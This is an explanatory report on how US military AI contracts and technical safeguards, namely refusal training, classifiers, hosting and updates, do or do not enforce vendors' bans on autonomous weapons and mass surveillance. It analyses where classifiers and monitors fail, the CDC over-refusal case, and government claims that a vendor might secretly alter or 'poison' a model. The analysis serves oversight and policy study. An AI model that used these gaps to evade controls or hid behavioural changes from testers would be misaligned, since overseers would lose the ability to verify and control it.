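Much less is known about xAI. The Decoder reports that it holds a classified contract, and thezvi wrote in early March that it had already signed one. The government has released documents about xAI's and Google's deals to The Intercept, and they do not include an oversight section like OpenAI's. But they do not yet include the companies' contracts for classified networks, so they are weak evidence of what those contracts contain.

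EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that on 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including Google, for AI on classified networks, and described the purpose as supporting lawful operations. Antena 3 also names Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI. The contracts are not public. It is unclear whether the agreements with OpenAI and Google added anything to their earlier deals.

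### One use under each contract

In a hypothetical case, a model on a server at headquarters reads sensor reports from part of the front, identifies enemy lorries and sends their positions to armed drones, which attack the lorries. The commander has chosen the area, a two-hour period and the type of target. Officials have approved the system under Directive 3000.09, and no law or policy requires anyone to approve the individual strikes.

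Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare would probably rule out an attack in which the commander chooses the area and time but never sees the target. The Pentagon could argue that her choice makes the attack a human decision, and no public definition settles the point. According to thezvi, the ban covered autonomous weapons without a human in the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it. That leaves unclear whether the commander counts as part of the chain. Amodei's reason for the ban suggests she does not. He was worried about mistakes, and she would have no opportunity to notice that one of the targeted lorries was actually an ambulance. Under the language the Pentagon proposed to Anthropic, the attack could go ahead if officials considered her supervision appropriate.

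OpenAI's published clause seems to allow this use. The prohibition applies only where a rule requires human control, and no rule requires it for these strikes. OpenAI could reply that Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgment over every use of force, and that this amounts to requiring human control. But the commander's decision would probably satisfy that requirement, and the model would arguably not be directing the drones "independently". In either case, the contract would also require rigorous testing of the system.

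OpenAI says its models cannot power autonomous weapons. Its main argument is that the contract covers only models in the cloud, and a fully autonomous weapon would need one on board. That limit would exclude a drone that carries the model, but the argument is less convincing for this example, in which the model stays on a server and only the coordinates are sent.

Google's terms come closest to describing the example, because they mention target selection. But they allow it with "appropriate" oversight, which on Toh's reading need not include approval of each strike. If Bullock is right, the Pentagon could go ahead without any oversight and not breach the terms. Outsiders can't tell whether xAI's contract allows the use. If it contains only the standard language from Hegseth's memorandum, it does, because the use is lawful.

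### Who decides what is lawful, and what happens when policy changes

In practice the Pentagon's own lawyers decide first whether a planned use is lawful. None of the published or reported terms requires the Pentagon to ask the vendor, and Google's contract reportedly denies the company any veto over lawful decisions. A company that disagreed could sue over the contract, but only if it found out about the use. Altman has said that it isn't OpenAI's place to interpret the law, but also that the company would refuse to take part in anything unconstitutional, whatever the Pentagon thought. As thezvi points out, these positions are hard to reconcile, because a company would have to interpret the Constitution to refuse an order as unconstitutional.

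The contracts also differ in how a change in Pentagon policy would affect them. Anthropic's bans did not refer to that policy, so a new directive would not have affected them, although Anthropic could have relaxed them itself. The meaning of "appropriate" in Google's contract could change whenever the Pentagon changed its view of how much supervision a weapon needs, even if no one amended the contract.

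OpenAI says its contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen it. According to thezvi, almost all legal opinions on the published text disagree, though there is a case for reading the reference to Directive 3000.09 this way. The text gives the directive's date, 25 January 2023, only in the sentence about testing, and the condition about human control has no date. Suppose current policy required a person to approve every strike on a building, and the Pentagon then abolished that rule. On OpenAI's reading, its model still could not direct such strikes independently, but on the other reading it could as soon as the rule was abolished.

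This could matter soon, because Trump has ordered an update of Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon may not even need a new policy, because Hegseth's memorandum created a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. The memorandum does not mention the directive, but the directive is not a statute, so the board may be able to waive its rules, and a waived rule arguably no longer "requires" anything.

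Congress could tighten the limits by banning a use, which every "any lawful use" contract would then exclude without renegotiation. Axios reported in April that outside groups hoped for safeguards on military AI in the annual defence bill. Until such a law exists, much of the US policy on these uses is whatever the Pentagon and each vendor agree. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) calls this "regulation by contract" and describes it as flexible but profoundly inadequate. One weakness is that the Pentagon can turn to another vendor. On 27 February, it lost patience with Anthropic's terms and within hours signed with OpenAI on different ones.

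The wording may also affect what a vendor is allowed to build. According to thezvi, both sides cared so much about "all lawful use" because they believed a company that had agreed to it could not legally design its model to refuse a lawful request, though thezvi does not vouch for that legal theory. OpenAI says it kept full discretion over its safety controls, but the published clauses do not show what would happen if those controls blocked a use the Pentagon considered lawful.

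## Technical means of blocking a use: refusals, classifiers, hosting and updates

A ban in a contract works only if the customer obeys it or the vendor can enforce it. Vendors can enforce a ban technically by training the model to refuse, adding a classifier that blocks prompts or answers, controlling the servers that run the model, or changing the model's behaviour in a later version. They use all four methods with ordinary customers, but armed forces often run models on networks the vendor can't reach.

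### Training a model to refuse

Developers train a model to refuse by giving it many sample requests and reinforcing the answers they want, including refusals of requests they consider harmful. This adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The trained model tends to refuse such requests, but it contains no list of banned topics that anyone could read or edit. For example, the consumer version of ChatGPT declines to help prioritise targets for drone strikes, according to The Intercept.

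A model's tendency to refuse certain requests is part of its weights, so a copy on a server with no connection to the vendor refuses much the same requests as one in the vendor's data centre. But refusals depend only on what is in the conversation, so the model may refuse a harmless request or answer one that the vendor forbids. The vendor has to estimate from tests how often each error happens.

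In 2025 the commercial version of Claude needlessly refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the agency suspected malice or negligence.

In a war, a needless refusal could get people killed. A model that declines every question about targets would also decline to tell an officer that the report used to select a target is two years old. Vendors therefore have good reason to offer the military a version that refuses less, but they must still decide which refusals to keep.

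### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

The Pentagon asked OpenAI for models that rarely refuse requests, but both sides deny that this became part of their contract. The Intercept obtained a version of the contract, labelled P00003, that required OpenAI to test and refine "Mission Models", defined as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate document, which both sides signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded contract with the same label. The Intercept had asked only for final, executed contracts, and none of the released papers was marked as a draft.

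A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the outlet to disregard the confirmation. Days later, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and promised to send the correct one, but gave no date. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the Pentagon had proposed the phrase, OpenAI had rejected it and the Pentagon had removed it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI.

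The denials may well be true, since a draft and a final contract can carry the same label. But outsiders can't check them, because the version signed on 27 February has the same heading on testing and refining Mission Models, and the government blacked out all the text beneath it. The Pentagon's statement would also be true if an earlier contract had contained the phrase and a later one dropped it, but Evans's denial rules that out. Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon wanted the phrase.

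It is less clear what the phrase would have required. A refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. A model that refuses 20 of 1,000 test prompts has a rate of 2 per cent, whether or not those refusals were sensible. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that minimal refusal probably means "little or no safeguards". The phrase could also mean removing needless refusals like those at the public health agency. A contract could settle the matter by listing the requests that the model should still refuse.

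### What a classifier can detect

A classifier can check a prompt before it reaches the model, or an answer before it reaches the user. It scores the text, and the system blocks the text or alerts someone if the score exceeds a threshold the operator sets. A vendor can usually adjust a classifier much faster than it can retrain a large model. But the classifier has to run alongside the model, and its developers need realistic examples of forbidden requests, which are scarce when the real ones are on classified networks.

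A lower classifier threshold blocks more forbidden prompts but also more permitted ones. Suppose a headquarters sends 100,000 prompts a day and 100 of them break the vendor's rules. A low threshold blocks 90 of the 100 but also 1 per cent of the permitted prompts, or 999, so only about one in 12 blocked prompts breaks the rules. A higher threshold blocks only 100 permitted prompts but lets through 40 forbidden ones instead of 10. People could review the blocked prompts, but at three minutes each, the low threshold would require about 54 hours of review a day, or seven people working eight-hour shifts.

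These invented figures apply only if forbidden prompts look different from permitted ones, and often they look the same. In the earlier example of the enemy lorries, a user might ask for a list of every lorry in a set of sensor reports, with its position. No vendor objects if the list goes to an analyst who is counting supplies, but Anthropic's ban probably applies if it goes to armed drones that attack without anyone approving the targets. The text is the same in both cases, so the classifier gives it the same score and has to block both requests or neither. A more accurate classifier would not help, because the requests differ only in how the answer is used.

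Dario Amodei made a similar argument in a memo to Anthropic's staff about OpenAI's deal, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. He wrote that a model has no information on whether a human is in the loop, whether the data it analyses comes from Americans or foreigners, or whether people consented to its collection. He called such safeguards in military use "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater". He apologised after the memo leaked, according to Fortune (2026). The percentages are a guess, and he was writing about a competitor that had just won a deal he had refused, but the argument about missing information holds regardless of his motives.

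Classifiers are more useful when the text itself reveals the problem. A request for instructions to make a nerve agent, for example, is alarming no matter who receives the answer. Anthropic's two bans are harder to enforce with classifiers because they depend on facts about the operation that may not appear in the text. Whether an attack is autonomous depends on who approves it, and whether surveillance is domestic depends on whose records the analyst has loaded.

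The software around the model can record some of the missing information, such as where a list goes, whether an officer has approved it and which database the records came from. A control in that software could stop any target from reaching a launcher without a recorded approval. But the Pentagon or an integrator such as Palantir builds the software, so the vendor would have to rely on them to install the control and leave it on.

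### Who runs the model

Whoever runs the servers can decide who gets an account, which tools the model can use and what the logs contain, and can switch the model off. A vendor can use hosting as a control only if it runs the servers itself or has a right to instruct the company that does.

The table describes the usual position in four arrangements. A contract can give the vendor more or less access.

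| Where the model runs | Can the vendor see the use? | Can it block the use? | Can it withdraw the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's own cloud | Usually, within the limits of its privacy terms | Yes, through refusals and classifiers that it can change at any time | Yes, by closing the account |
| A classified cloud run by another company | Only if the customer or host shares the records | Through trained refusals, or a classifier that the customer lets it run | Only with the help of the host or customer; it can withhold new versions |
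| A copy held by the customer | No | Only through refusals trained before delivery | Not technically; it can end support or go to court |
| Open weights, which anyone can download | No | Only through refusals trained before release, which may not last | No, since copies are already in circulation |

The Pentagon may already have access to open models. One of the companies in the 1 May agreements is Reflection, a startup that develops open-source AI, according to DW. If the Pentagon holds a copy of an open model, the developer's later decision to forbid a use will have little effect on that copy.

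### Claude Gov

Claude Gov belongs in the second row. Suppose an analyst uses it to sort purchased location records on a million Americans, which Anthropic's policy presumably forbids as mass surveillance. The built-in monitor can only record a risk score, which Anthropic cannot read. Unless the model refuses, the analyst gets her result, and Anthropic cannot object because it never learns of the breach.

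The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the usage policy for Pentagon work "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic is "incapable" of enforcing technologically. The company had already told the federal appeals court in Washington in April that it had no visibility into deployed models and no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Both statements served Anthropic's legal defence, but they are consistent with what Amodei said when Bloomberg asked whether the US military had used Claude in the Minab school strike. He said he did not know, according to The Intercept.

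If government officials can read the recorded scores, an inspector general could still pull the hundred highest-scoring prompts from a month and ask what each was for. The customer would be reviewing its own use after the fact, and the review would depend on the customer wanting to do it.

### OpenAI's safety controls

OpenAI says its arrangement is stronger. In its account of the February deal, OpenAI wrote that other AI companies had "reduced or removed their safety guardrails" and relied mainly on usage policies. It did not name Anthropic there, but the description largely fits Claude Gov.

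The company had considered the question before it signed. According to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026), its ideas included keeping the ability to strengthen its monitoring as it learned from real use, and having researchers with security clearances track that use. The deal it announced the next day has three technical or practical safeguards besides the contract:

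- The models run only in the cloud, never on a device such as a drone.
- OpenAI runs a "safety stack", its term for the controls around the model, and can update the classifiers in it.
- Cleared engineers help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop".

OpenAI says this will allow it to "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. If so, it has much more power than Anthropic had with Claude Gov, where the monitor could only record. But the claim holds only if the classifiers process every prompt, the results reach OpenAI's own staff, and those staff are free to block a use without the Pentagon's permission. Even then, a classifier would give the same score to both lists of lorries.

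Cleared staff could fill part of that gap, because a person at a headquarters may learn where a list goes, but this is probably not their job. The contract version of 27 February, as The Intercept describes it, provides for OpenAI engineers to help government employees install and use the system, including at combatant commands. OpenAI's phrase "in the loop" does not seem to mean that its researchers approve each use, since the company describes their role as helping to improve the systems over time. Anyone with a clearance is also forbidden to share classified information with colleagues who lack one, so an engineer who saw a worrying use might be unable to describe it to the executives who could end the contract.

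Outsiders can verify very little of this. The released contract confirms that there are embedded engineers, but its section on oversight is blacked out. OpenAI also announced the safeguards before the two sides had settled the details. On 4 March its head of US national security policy, Connie LaRossa, said the terms were "still being negotiated", according to The Decoder. The Decoder also reported a three-month period to work out open questions, including the technical safety mechanisms. Four days before LaRossa's statement, the company had said it was confident that its models could not power autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

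An inspector general with the right clearances could test OpenAI's controls without publishing any secrets. She could submit prompts that the contract plainly forbids, record which ones the controls stopped, and check whether OpenAI's staff received an alert. Outsiders would learn more from a published summary of the results than from the companies' descriptions. No such test appears to be public.

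### Google's adjustable filters

The Information reported that Google's agreement with the Pentagon requires the company to help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request. Reuters summarised the report in *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026), published by The Star. Axios contrasted this duty with the "full discretion" that OpenAI says it keeps over its own controls.

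"Adjust" could mean raising the filter's threshold so that it stops blocking 900 permitted requests a day in the example with 100,000 prompts. That would be sensible for a customer whose work involves weapons and violence. It could also mean switching off an entire category, such as requests about targeting people. The reported wording does not show whether Google can decline a particular adjustment.

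If Google cannot decline, its filters can still catch mistakes and misuse by individual soldiers, provided the Pentagon wants to catch them, but they cannot enforce Google's stated limits against the Pentagon. The reported duty is consistent with the Pentagon's earlier requests to the industry. According to The Star, Reuters had earlier reported that officials were pressing AI companies to provide their tools on classified networks without the standard restrictions for users.

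Contract guidance that the Pentagon issued in October also lets its buyers ask vendors about content moderation, safeguards and other controls on a model's output, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. A contractor would have 15 business days to respond to a written notice of an output that may not comply. The guidance covers political neutrality and factual accuracy, so it does not forbid refusals of military tasks as such. It may not apply to classified systems at all. The White House budget office memorandum it is based on exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to follow the memorandum there where practicable, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*.

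### Changes through updates

A vendor that hosts a model on its own cloud can replace it overnight with one that refuses more requests. Anthropic cannot do this with Claude Gov, because each new version must first pass tests by the Pentagon and the cloud providers.

An open attempt to block a use through an update would therefore probably fail. If Anthropic announced that the next Claude Gov would refuse to rank human targets, the Pentagon would notice the change in its tests, reject the new version and keep the old one. It would lose only the new version's improvements. That loss matters when better models appear every few months, but it would not stop the use.

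The government came to base its case against Anthropic on the danger that the company might secretly change Claude. On 17 March Emil Michael said that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His next statement, a week later, covered only the risk from updates. Government lawyers later argued that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" model. The court answered that the Pentagon controls when a new model goes into service, and that the government had offered no evidence that its tests would miss such a defect. It added that many of the Pentagon's IT suppliers could try the same thing.

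The tests use prompts that imitate real work and compare the answers with earlier results and with human responses. They are reasonably good at finding common faults but can easily miss rare ones. If a fault appears in one prompt out of 5,000, a test with 2,000 random prompts will miss it with a probability of 0.9998^2000, or about 67 per cent. Michael's concern therefore has some basis, but it applies to every vendor and to honest mistakes as much as to sabotage. Vendors cannot legitimately use this weakness to enforce their rules, because a vendor that hid a refusal from its customer's testers would be doing what the government accused Anthropic of planning.

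If new or updated classifiers count as material modifications under NSPM-11, President Trump's June memorandum, OpenAI would need the Pentagon's consent for each one, which would limit its "full discretion."

### Replaceable models whose outputs are never commands

Customers can also design their systems so that no single vendor's controls matter much. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, propose such a design in response to the Anthropic dispute. By "decision sovereignty" they mean that the state keeps control of six things, even when it buys the models:

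- which outputs may inform which actions
- which model handles each task
- which version runs, and when it changes
- what the system refuses or sends to a superior
- the logs
- the final approval

They argue that vendors can influence military decisions without formal authority, for instance by building in refusals, changing a model, or threatening to withdraw it. The influence can also be subtle, since staff who work with one model for years may come to treat its limits as normal practice. They also worry that the customer may be unable to reconstruct why a model suppressed or changed an answer. The Brennan Center similarly questions whether the Pentagon has the data it needs to monitor the performance of proprietary systems.

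Under this proposed design, a commercial model would produce the list of 40 targets in a standard format that any competing model could also use. State-owned software would check each entry against the military's rules and send doubtful ones to a more senior officer. It would log the prompt, the model's version and every human decision. Only an authorised person could turn a recommendation into an order to strike. If the vendor withdrew its model, the software would switch to another model or a simpler backup, and the rules, logs and approvals would stay the same.

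Such a system would greatly weaken a vendor's veto, because as long as one capable vendor is willing to do the work, another's refusal causes only some delay and perhaps a worse answer. The system would also provide a safeguard that a classifier cannot, since it acts at the point where a list turns into an attack. But the state would control that safeguard, so a government that wanted drones to attack lorries without individual approval could change the rule in its own software, and no vendor would be in a position to object.

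Wei and Shu describe their argument as "conceptual rather than experimental". They report no tests of how quickly one model can replace another or whether officers make better decisions with such a system. The design is a public version of their own framework, the Energetic Paradigm, whose internal methods they withhold as trade secrets, so other researchers cannot test the original. They leave measures of how well a system survives a change of vendor to future research.

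The Pentagon's move away from Claude is still unfinished after about six months. A standard format would probably have shortened it, but staff would still have to repeat much of the testing, because two models can fill in the same form and make different mistakes. The Pentagon now has several suppliers for its classified networks. Michael told CNBC that relying on only one company would have been irresponsible, according to The Commercial Dispatch.

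## Ending the service: when a vendor may terminate and what follows

A vendor that cannot block a forbidden use technically may still be able to stop supplying the model. It can do this in four ways, which differ mainly in how much else they interrupt:

- **Halting one use** leaves the rest of the service running. The model might stop ranking human targets but continue to translate reports.
- **Suspending an account** cuts off one user or unit, often while the vendor looks into a complaint.
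- **Ending a contract** stops everything the vendor supplies under it before the agreed date.
- **Declining to renew** means that the vendor keeps working until the contract expires and then leaves.

A vendor needs no justification to let a contract expire. To end one early, it normally needs a right written into the contract or a serious breach by the customer.

### What happened when Google, SpaceX and Microsoft withdrew services

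Google left Project Maven by letting its contract expire. On 1 June 2018, after employee protests against the project, the head of Google's cloud business, Diane Greene, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019. The Pentagon had about nine months to find other suppliers, and the project continued without Google, growing into the Maven Smart System that US forces used against Iran. Google stayed on good enough terms with the Pentagon to win a share of a large cloud contract in 2022.

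SpaceX came closer to halting a single use. Ukrainian forces relied on Starlink, the company's satellite internet service, for communications and for steering drones. In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, but the drones lost their connection on the way. Walter Isaacson originally wrote in his 2023 biography of Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, that Musk had told engineers to switch off coverage near the Crimean coast. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on and that he had refused an urgent request to activate it. Isaacson accepted this and corrected his account.

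In July 2025 Reuters reported a separate episode, citing three people familiar with the order. They said Musk had told staff to cut Starlink coverage in parts of Ukraine, including Kherson, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in late September 2022. At least 100 terminals reportedly lost service, and Ukrainian troops failed to encircle a Russian position at the town of Beryslav. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If Reuters is right, a vendor affected a battle in progress. SpaceX could do this because it runs the satellites and can limit coverage by area, whereas Anthropic has no comparable control over Claude on classified networks. In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it was buying Starlink service for Ukraine under a contract whose terms are not public.

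Microsoft cut off some services to one military unit. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Israel's Unit 8200, a military surveillance agency, had been storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud since 2022. Microsoft, whose terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, hired outside lawyers to investigate. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft's other work for the ministry, including cybersecurity, continued.

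Smith said the investigators had not read the customer's data, because Microsoft had promised to keep it private. They used the company's business records, which supported parts of The Guardian's report. So a vendor can sometimes find evidence of a breach without seeing any content, particularly if the use needs unusually large amounts of storage. A list of 40 targets would be much harder to detect this way, because it takes up so little space. Even with its business records, Microsoft had missed the breach for years, and a review it published in May 2025 had found no evidence that the ministry was violating its terms.

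The withdrawal may have had little effect on the surveillance. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre within days of the August article, well before Microsoft acted, and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

### How long termination takes

To terminate a contract over a forbidden use, a vendor has to learn of the use, show that it broke the terms and give any notice the contract requires. The service itself then has to stop, which may take longer than ending the contract.

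| Step | What can delay it | How long it may take |
|---|---|---|
| Learning of the use | Classified networks, intermediaries, secrecy rules | About three years at Microsoft, which learned from the press |
| Showing a breach | Missing records, vague terms | 50 days at Microsoft from the article to the announcement |
| Giving notice | The terms of the contract | Often 30 days in commercial contracts; none if the vendor may suspend at once |
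| Stopping the service | Copies the vendor cannot reach, lack of a replacement | Minutes on the vendor's own cloud; about seven months for Claude at the Pentagon |

Suppose an armed force starts using a model for a forbidden purpose on the first day of a war. A newspaper reveals this on day 20, the vendor takes two weeks to confirm it, and the contract requires 30 days' notice. The service would stop on day 64, even if the vendor could switch off the model as soon as the notice period ended. By comparison, US forces hit more than 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days. Without the notice period, the service would stop on day 34, four days before the end of a campaign of that length.

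Termination is more useful against long-running programmes than against short operations. If a vendor discovered a five-year population monitoring programme after six months and took another three months to withdraw, the programme would lose most of its operating time. A one-night raid will be over before anyone at the vendor hears of it. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance is therefore somewhat easier to enforce by termination than its ban on autonomous warfare, although surveillance is also easier to keep secret.

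### The government's right to leave and the vendor's duty to stay

Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the US government's main purchasing rules, an agency can usually terminate an ordinary contract "for convenience", but the contractor has no equivalent right. The agency does not have to show that the contractor did anything wrong. It pays for the work done and for reasonable costs of winding down, but not for the profit the contractor expected from the rest of the contract.

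The vendor must also usually keep working during a dispute. A vendor that believes the Pentagon has broken its usage policy would submit a claim to the contracting officer, the official in charge of the contract. For a claim above $100,000, the officer has 60 days to decide or to set a date for a decision. The vendor can then appeal to a board or to the Court of Federal Claims, but an appeal may take years. If the vendor stops work in the meantime, the government can terminate the contract for default and charge the vendor for the extra cost of a replacement.

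A serious breach by the government can release the vendor from its duty to perform, but the vendor would have to decide to stop before any court had ruled that the breach was serious enough. The standard clause requires the vendor to keep working during disputes "arising under" the contract, which roughly means those that another clause in the contract can resolve. A stronger version also covers disputes "relating to" the contract, and the Pentagon can insert it if continued work is vital to national security. The stronger version would probably cover a claim that the military had misused a model, but the standard clause might not.

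Winning in court might not achieve much, because the Court of Federal Claims mainly awards money and generally cannot order the Pentagon to stop using a model in a forbidden way. A vendor that received every payment on time would also struggle to show how much money the forbidden use had cost it.

Some of these rules may not apply to the AI companies' 2025 deals. The deals are prototype agreements, and HigherGov, a database of federal awards, lists OpenAI's as an "other transaction" agreement. Congress created this category to attract companies that avoid normal procurement. The Federal Acquisition Regulation and the statute on contract disputes generally do not apply to it, so the government's right to terminate for convenience and the vendor's duty to continue depend on what the parties negotiate. Sample agreements from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, have allowed either side to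 terminate after consultation if a project no longer seems worth its cost.

A vendor could in principle negotiate the right to suspend service as soon as it has good evidence of a breach. It might later lose that right, because a successful prototype can lead to a production contract under the ordinary rules. If an integrator such as Palantir buys the model and resells it as part of a larger system, the vendor's rights depend on its agreement with the integrator. The integrator may still owe the Pentagon uninterrupted service, so it has a strong reason to refuse terms that let the vendor suspend service suddenly.

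### What the released contracts show

The Intercept's account of the released 2025–2026 paperwork does not mention a termination clause for any of the four companies. This is only weak evidence that none exists, since reporters often skip standard terms and the government blacked out much of the text. The redacted "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February contract could plausibly contain a right to suspend service. The government also withheld the descriptions of new work added in later versions of the contracts.

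HigherGov shows that the potential end date of OpenAI's agreement has moved from 15 June 2026 to 15 June 2027. If OpenAI wanted to let the agreement expire, as Google did with Maven, rather than accuse the Pentagon of wrongdoing, it might have to keep working until then.

OpenAI's public terms for some other government customers require it to notify the customer if an update materially reduces what the service can do. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to terminate with 30 days' notice. These terms do not govern the Pentagon agreement, but they illustrate how a vendor that tightens its controls to stop a forbidden use could give the customer a reason to go elsewhere.

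### OpenAI's statement that it "could terminate"

In its published account of the Pentagon deal, OpenAI wrote, "As with any contract, we could terminate it if the counterparty violates the terms," and added that it did not expect this to happen. The comparison with "any contract" is too simple. A vendor can usually stop work after a private customer's serious breach, but doing so is risky under an ordinary government contract, and under a prototype agreement the vendor's right to stop depends on the wording. The Intercept (2026) pointed out in March that neither OpenAI nor the government would release the contract, which could have settled whether OpenAI has that right.

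In *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, doubts that the right to terminate is worth much. Duffy calls the technical limits OpenAI negotiated "not insignificant", but writes that OpenAI can force the government to comply with the contract only through its freedom to walk away. Anthropic had assumed it had the same freedom, but when it refused the Pentagon's final offer, the government declared it a supply chain risk, and other companies began to drop its products. Duffy concludes that a safety commitment in a military contract can be trusted only as far as the government is willing to respect it.

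Anthropic's case differs from the one OpenAI described. Anthropic refused to accept new terms and said it would prefer to continue under the old ones. It did not accuse the Pentagon of a breach or terminate anything. A vendor that terminated over a proven violation would have a better argument in court and probably more public sympathy. But withdrawing a service the military was using could provoke a harsher reaction than Anthropic's refusal did.

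The right to terminate may have some value even if OpenAI never uses it. Pentagon lawyers who know that a breach could end the military's access to a model have a reason to advise against one, even without a warning from the vendor. The Pentagon had a lot to lose in February 2026. A senior official told Axios, in a remark Duffy quotes, that it would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle" Anthropic's tools. Outsiders would hardly notice if the threat worked, because they cannot count the uses that officials considered and dropped. The absence of any known termination by a vendor therefore does not show that the right is worthless.

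The threat of termination deters forbidden uses partly according to how likely the vendor is to discover them. Suppose replacing a model would cost the military $100 million in disruption, and the vendor has a 5 per cent chance of learning about a forbidden use and ending the service. The expected cost is $5 million, which officials might accept for a use they consider important. The chance may be lower on a classified network where the vendor sees no prompts. OpenAI's cleared staff could raise the chance if they see enough of the work and are allowed to report what they see.

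The threat of termination has been weaker since the Pentagon's agreements of 1 May with several of Anthropic's competitors, because losing one of several vendors matters much less than losing the only one. According to Valinsky's *Pentagon strikes deals with 7 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic* (2026), Claude had been the only model on the classified networks until shortly before the agreements. OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer all AI companies the same terms it had. If they had all accepted and enforced the same limits, the Pentagon could not have escaped them by switching vendors, but Google's reported terms are different.

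Threatening to end the service can also put the vendor at risk. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld one of the designations partly on evidence that Anthropic had told the government a potential operation would violate its terms, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). A vendor that warns its customer before terminating, as a fair procedure would require, may thus help the government argue that the vendor is unreliable. Seventeen former national security officials told the court in October that no company can keep its safety commitments "if any safeguard DOD dislikes" can lead to such a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

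A model that is clearly better than its rivals gives its vendor more bargaining power. Valinsky reports that the White House reopened talks with Anthropic in April after the company unveiled Mythos, a model that can find security flaws in software. The former officials also mentioned the Pentagon's continued interest in Mythos. But such a lead can be brief. Michael told reporters that the leading company changes every month, or perhaps every week.

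### The removal of Claude from Pentagon systems

The government, not Anthropic, ended the use of Claude. Officials had been considering a break since at least mid-February, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). When Amodei rejected the Pentagon's final offer on 26 February, he said Anthropic would help the Pentagon switch providers without disrupting military operations. In a statement on 5 March, he offered to keep supplying the models at nominal cost, with engineering support, for as long as the transition required and the government permitted.

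These offers reduced the risk to soldiers using Claude, but they also removed most of the leverage Anthropic might have had from threatening to withdraw suddenly during a war. Any vendor that doesn't want to endanger its users faces this conflict, because a Pentagon that believes the promise of a smooth handover has less reason to fear termination. Anthropic could not have switched off the deployed models anyway.

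On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but allowed six months for those that already used it, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Bans Federal Agencies From Using Anthropic's AI*. Hegseth said Anthropic would continue to serve the Pentagon for no more than six months. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, said it was removing the company from its AI platform and its main purchasing catalogue, which is easier than replacing a product on a classified network during a war.

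A Pentagon memorandum of 6 March gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's AI technology, a period that would have ended on 2 September. It set the same limit for contractors' work for the Pentagon. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reports that the key systems affected included those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, could grant exemptions for critical work with no viable alternative if the office concerned submitted a plan to limit the risk.

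US forces kept using Claude in the war with Iran. The Intercept, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Central Command used it for purposes including "target identification" after Hegseth's ban. On 17 March Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it would take more than a month to start moving away from the Anthropic products in use there, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). If his estimate was right, the first 38 days of strikes were over before the replacement began, even though the Pentagon wanted to leave and Anthropic had offered to help.

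Some parts of the military could act faster. On 20 March a Marine Corps colonel said the Corps would not use Claude in Maven, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. The Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to remove all Anthropic products by 1 September, according to an internal memorandum that Breaking Defense obtained. On 10 September Emil Michael said that Maven's work had moved to other models "months ago", while the transition as a whole was by then about 90 per cent complete.

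The way Claude was installed may have made it easier to replace. Lauren Kahn, a researcher on the aircraft experiments, told Scientific American that it sat "on top" of existing software, appeared only in certain places and could not launch a weapon. An integrator could therefore replace the model without rebuilding the databases and maps underneath, but would still have to check that the new model handled the same tasks well.

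By September the Pentagon was working towards a 30 September deadline for ending all Anthropic-related activities, according to Mondaq. The deadline fell seven months after Hegseth's announcement and four weeks after the memorandum's 180 days ended. After the appeals court ruled for the government on 25 September, a Pentagon spokesperson said the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*. The statement contains no figures for particular systems and no information on whether Davies granted any exemptions.

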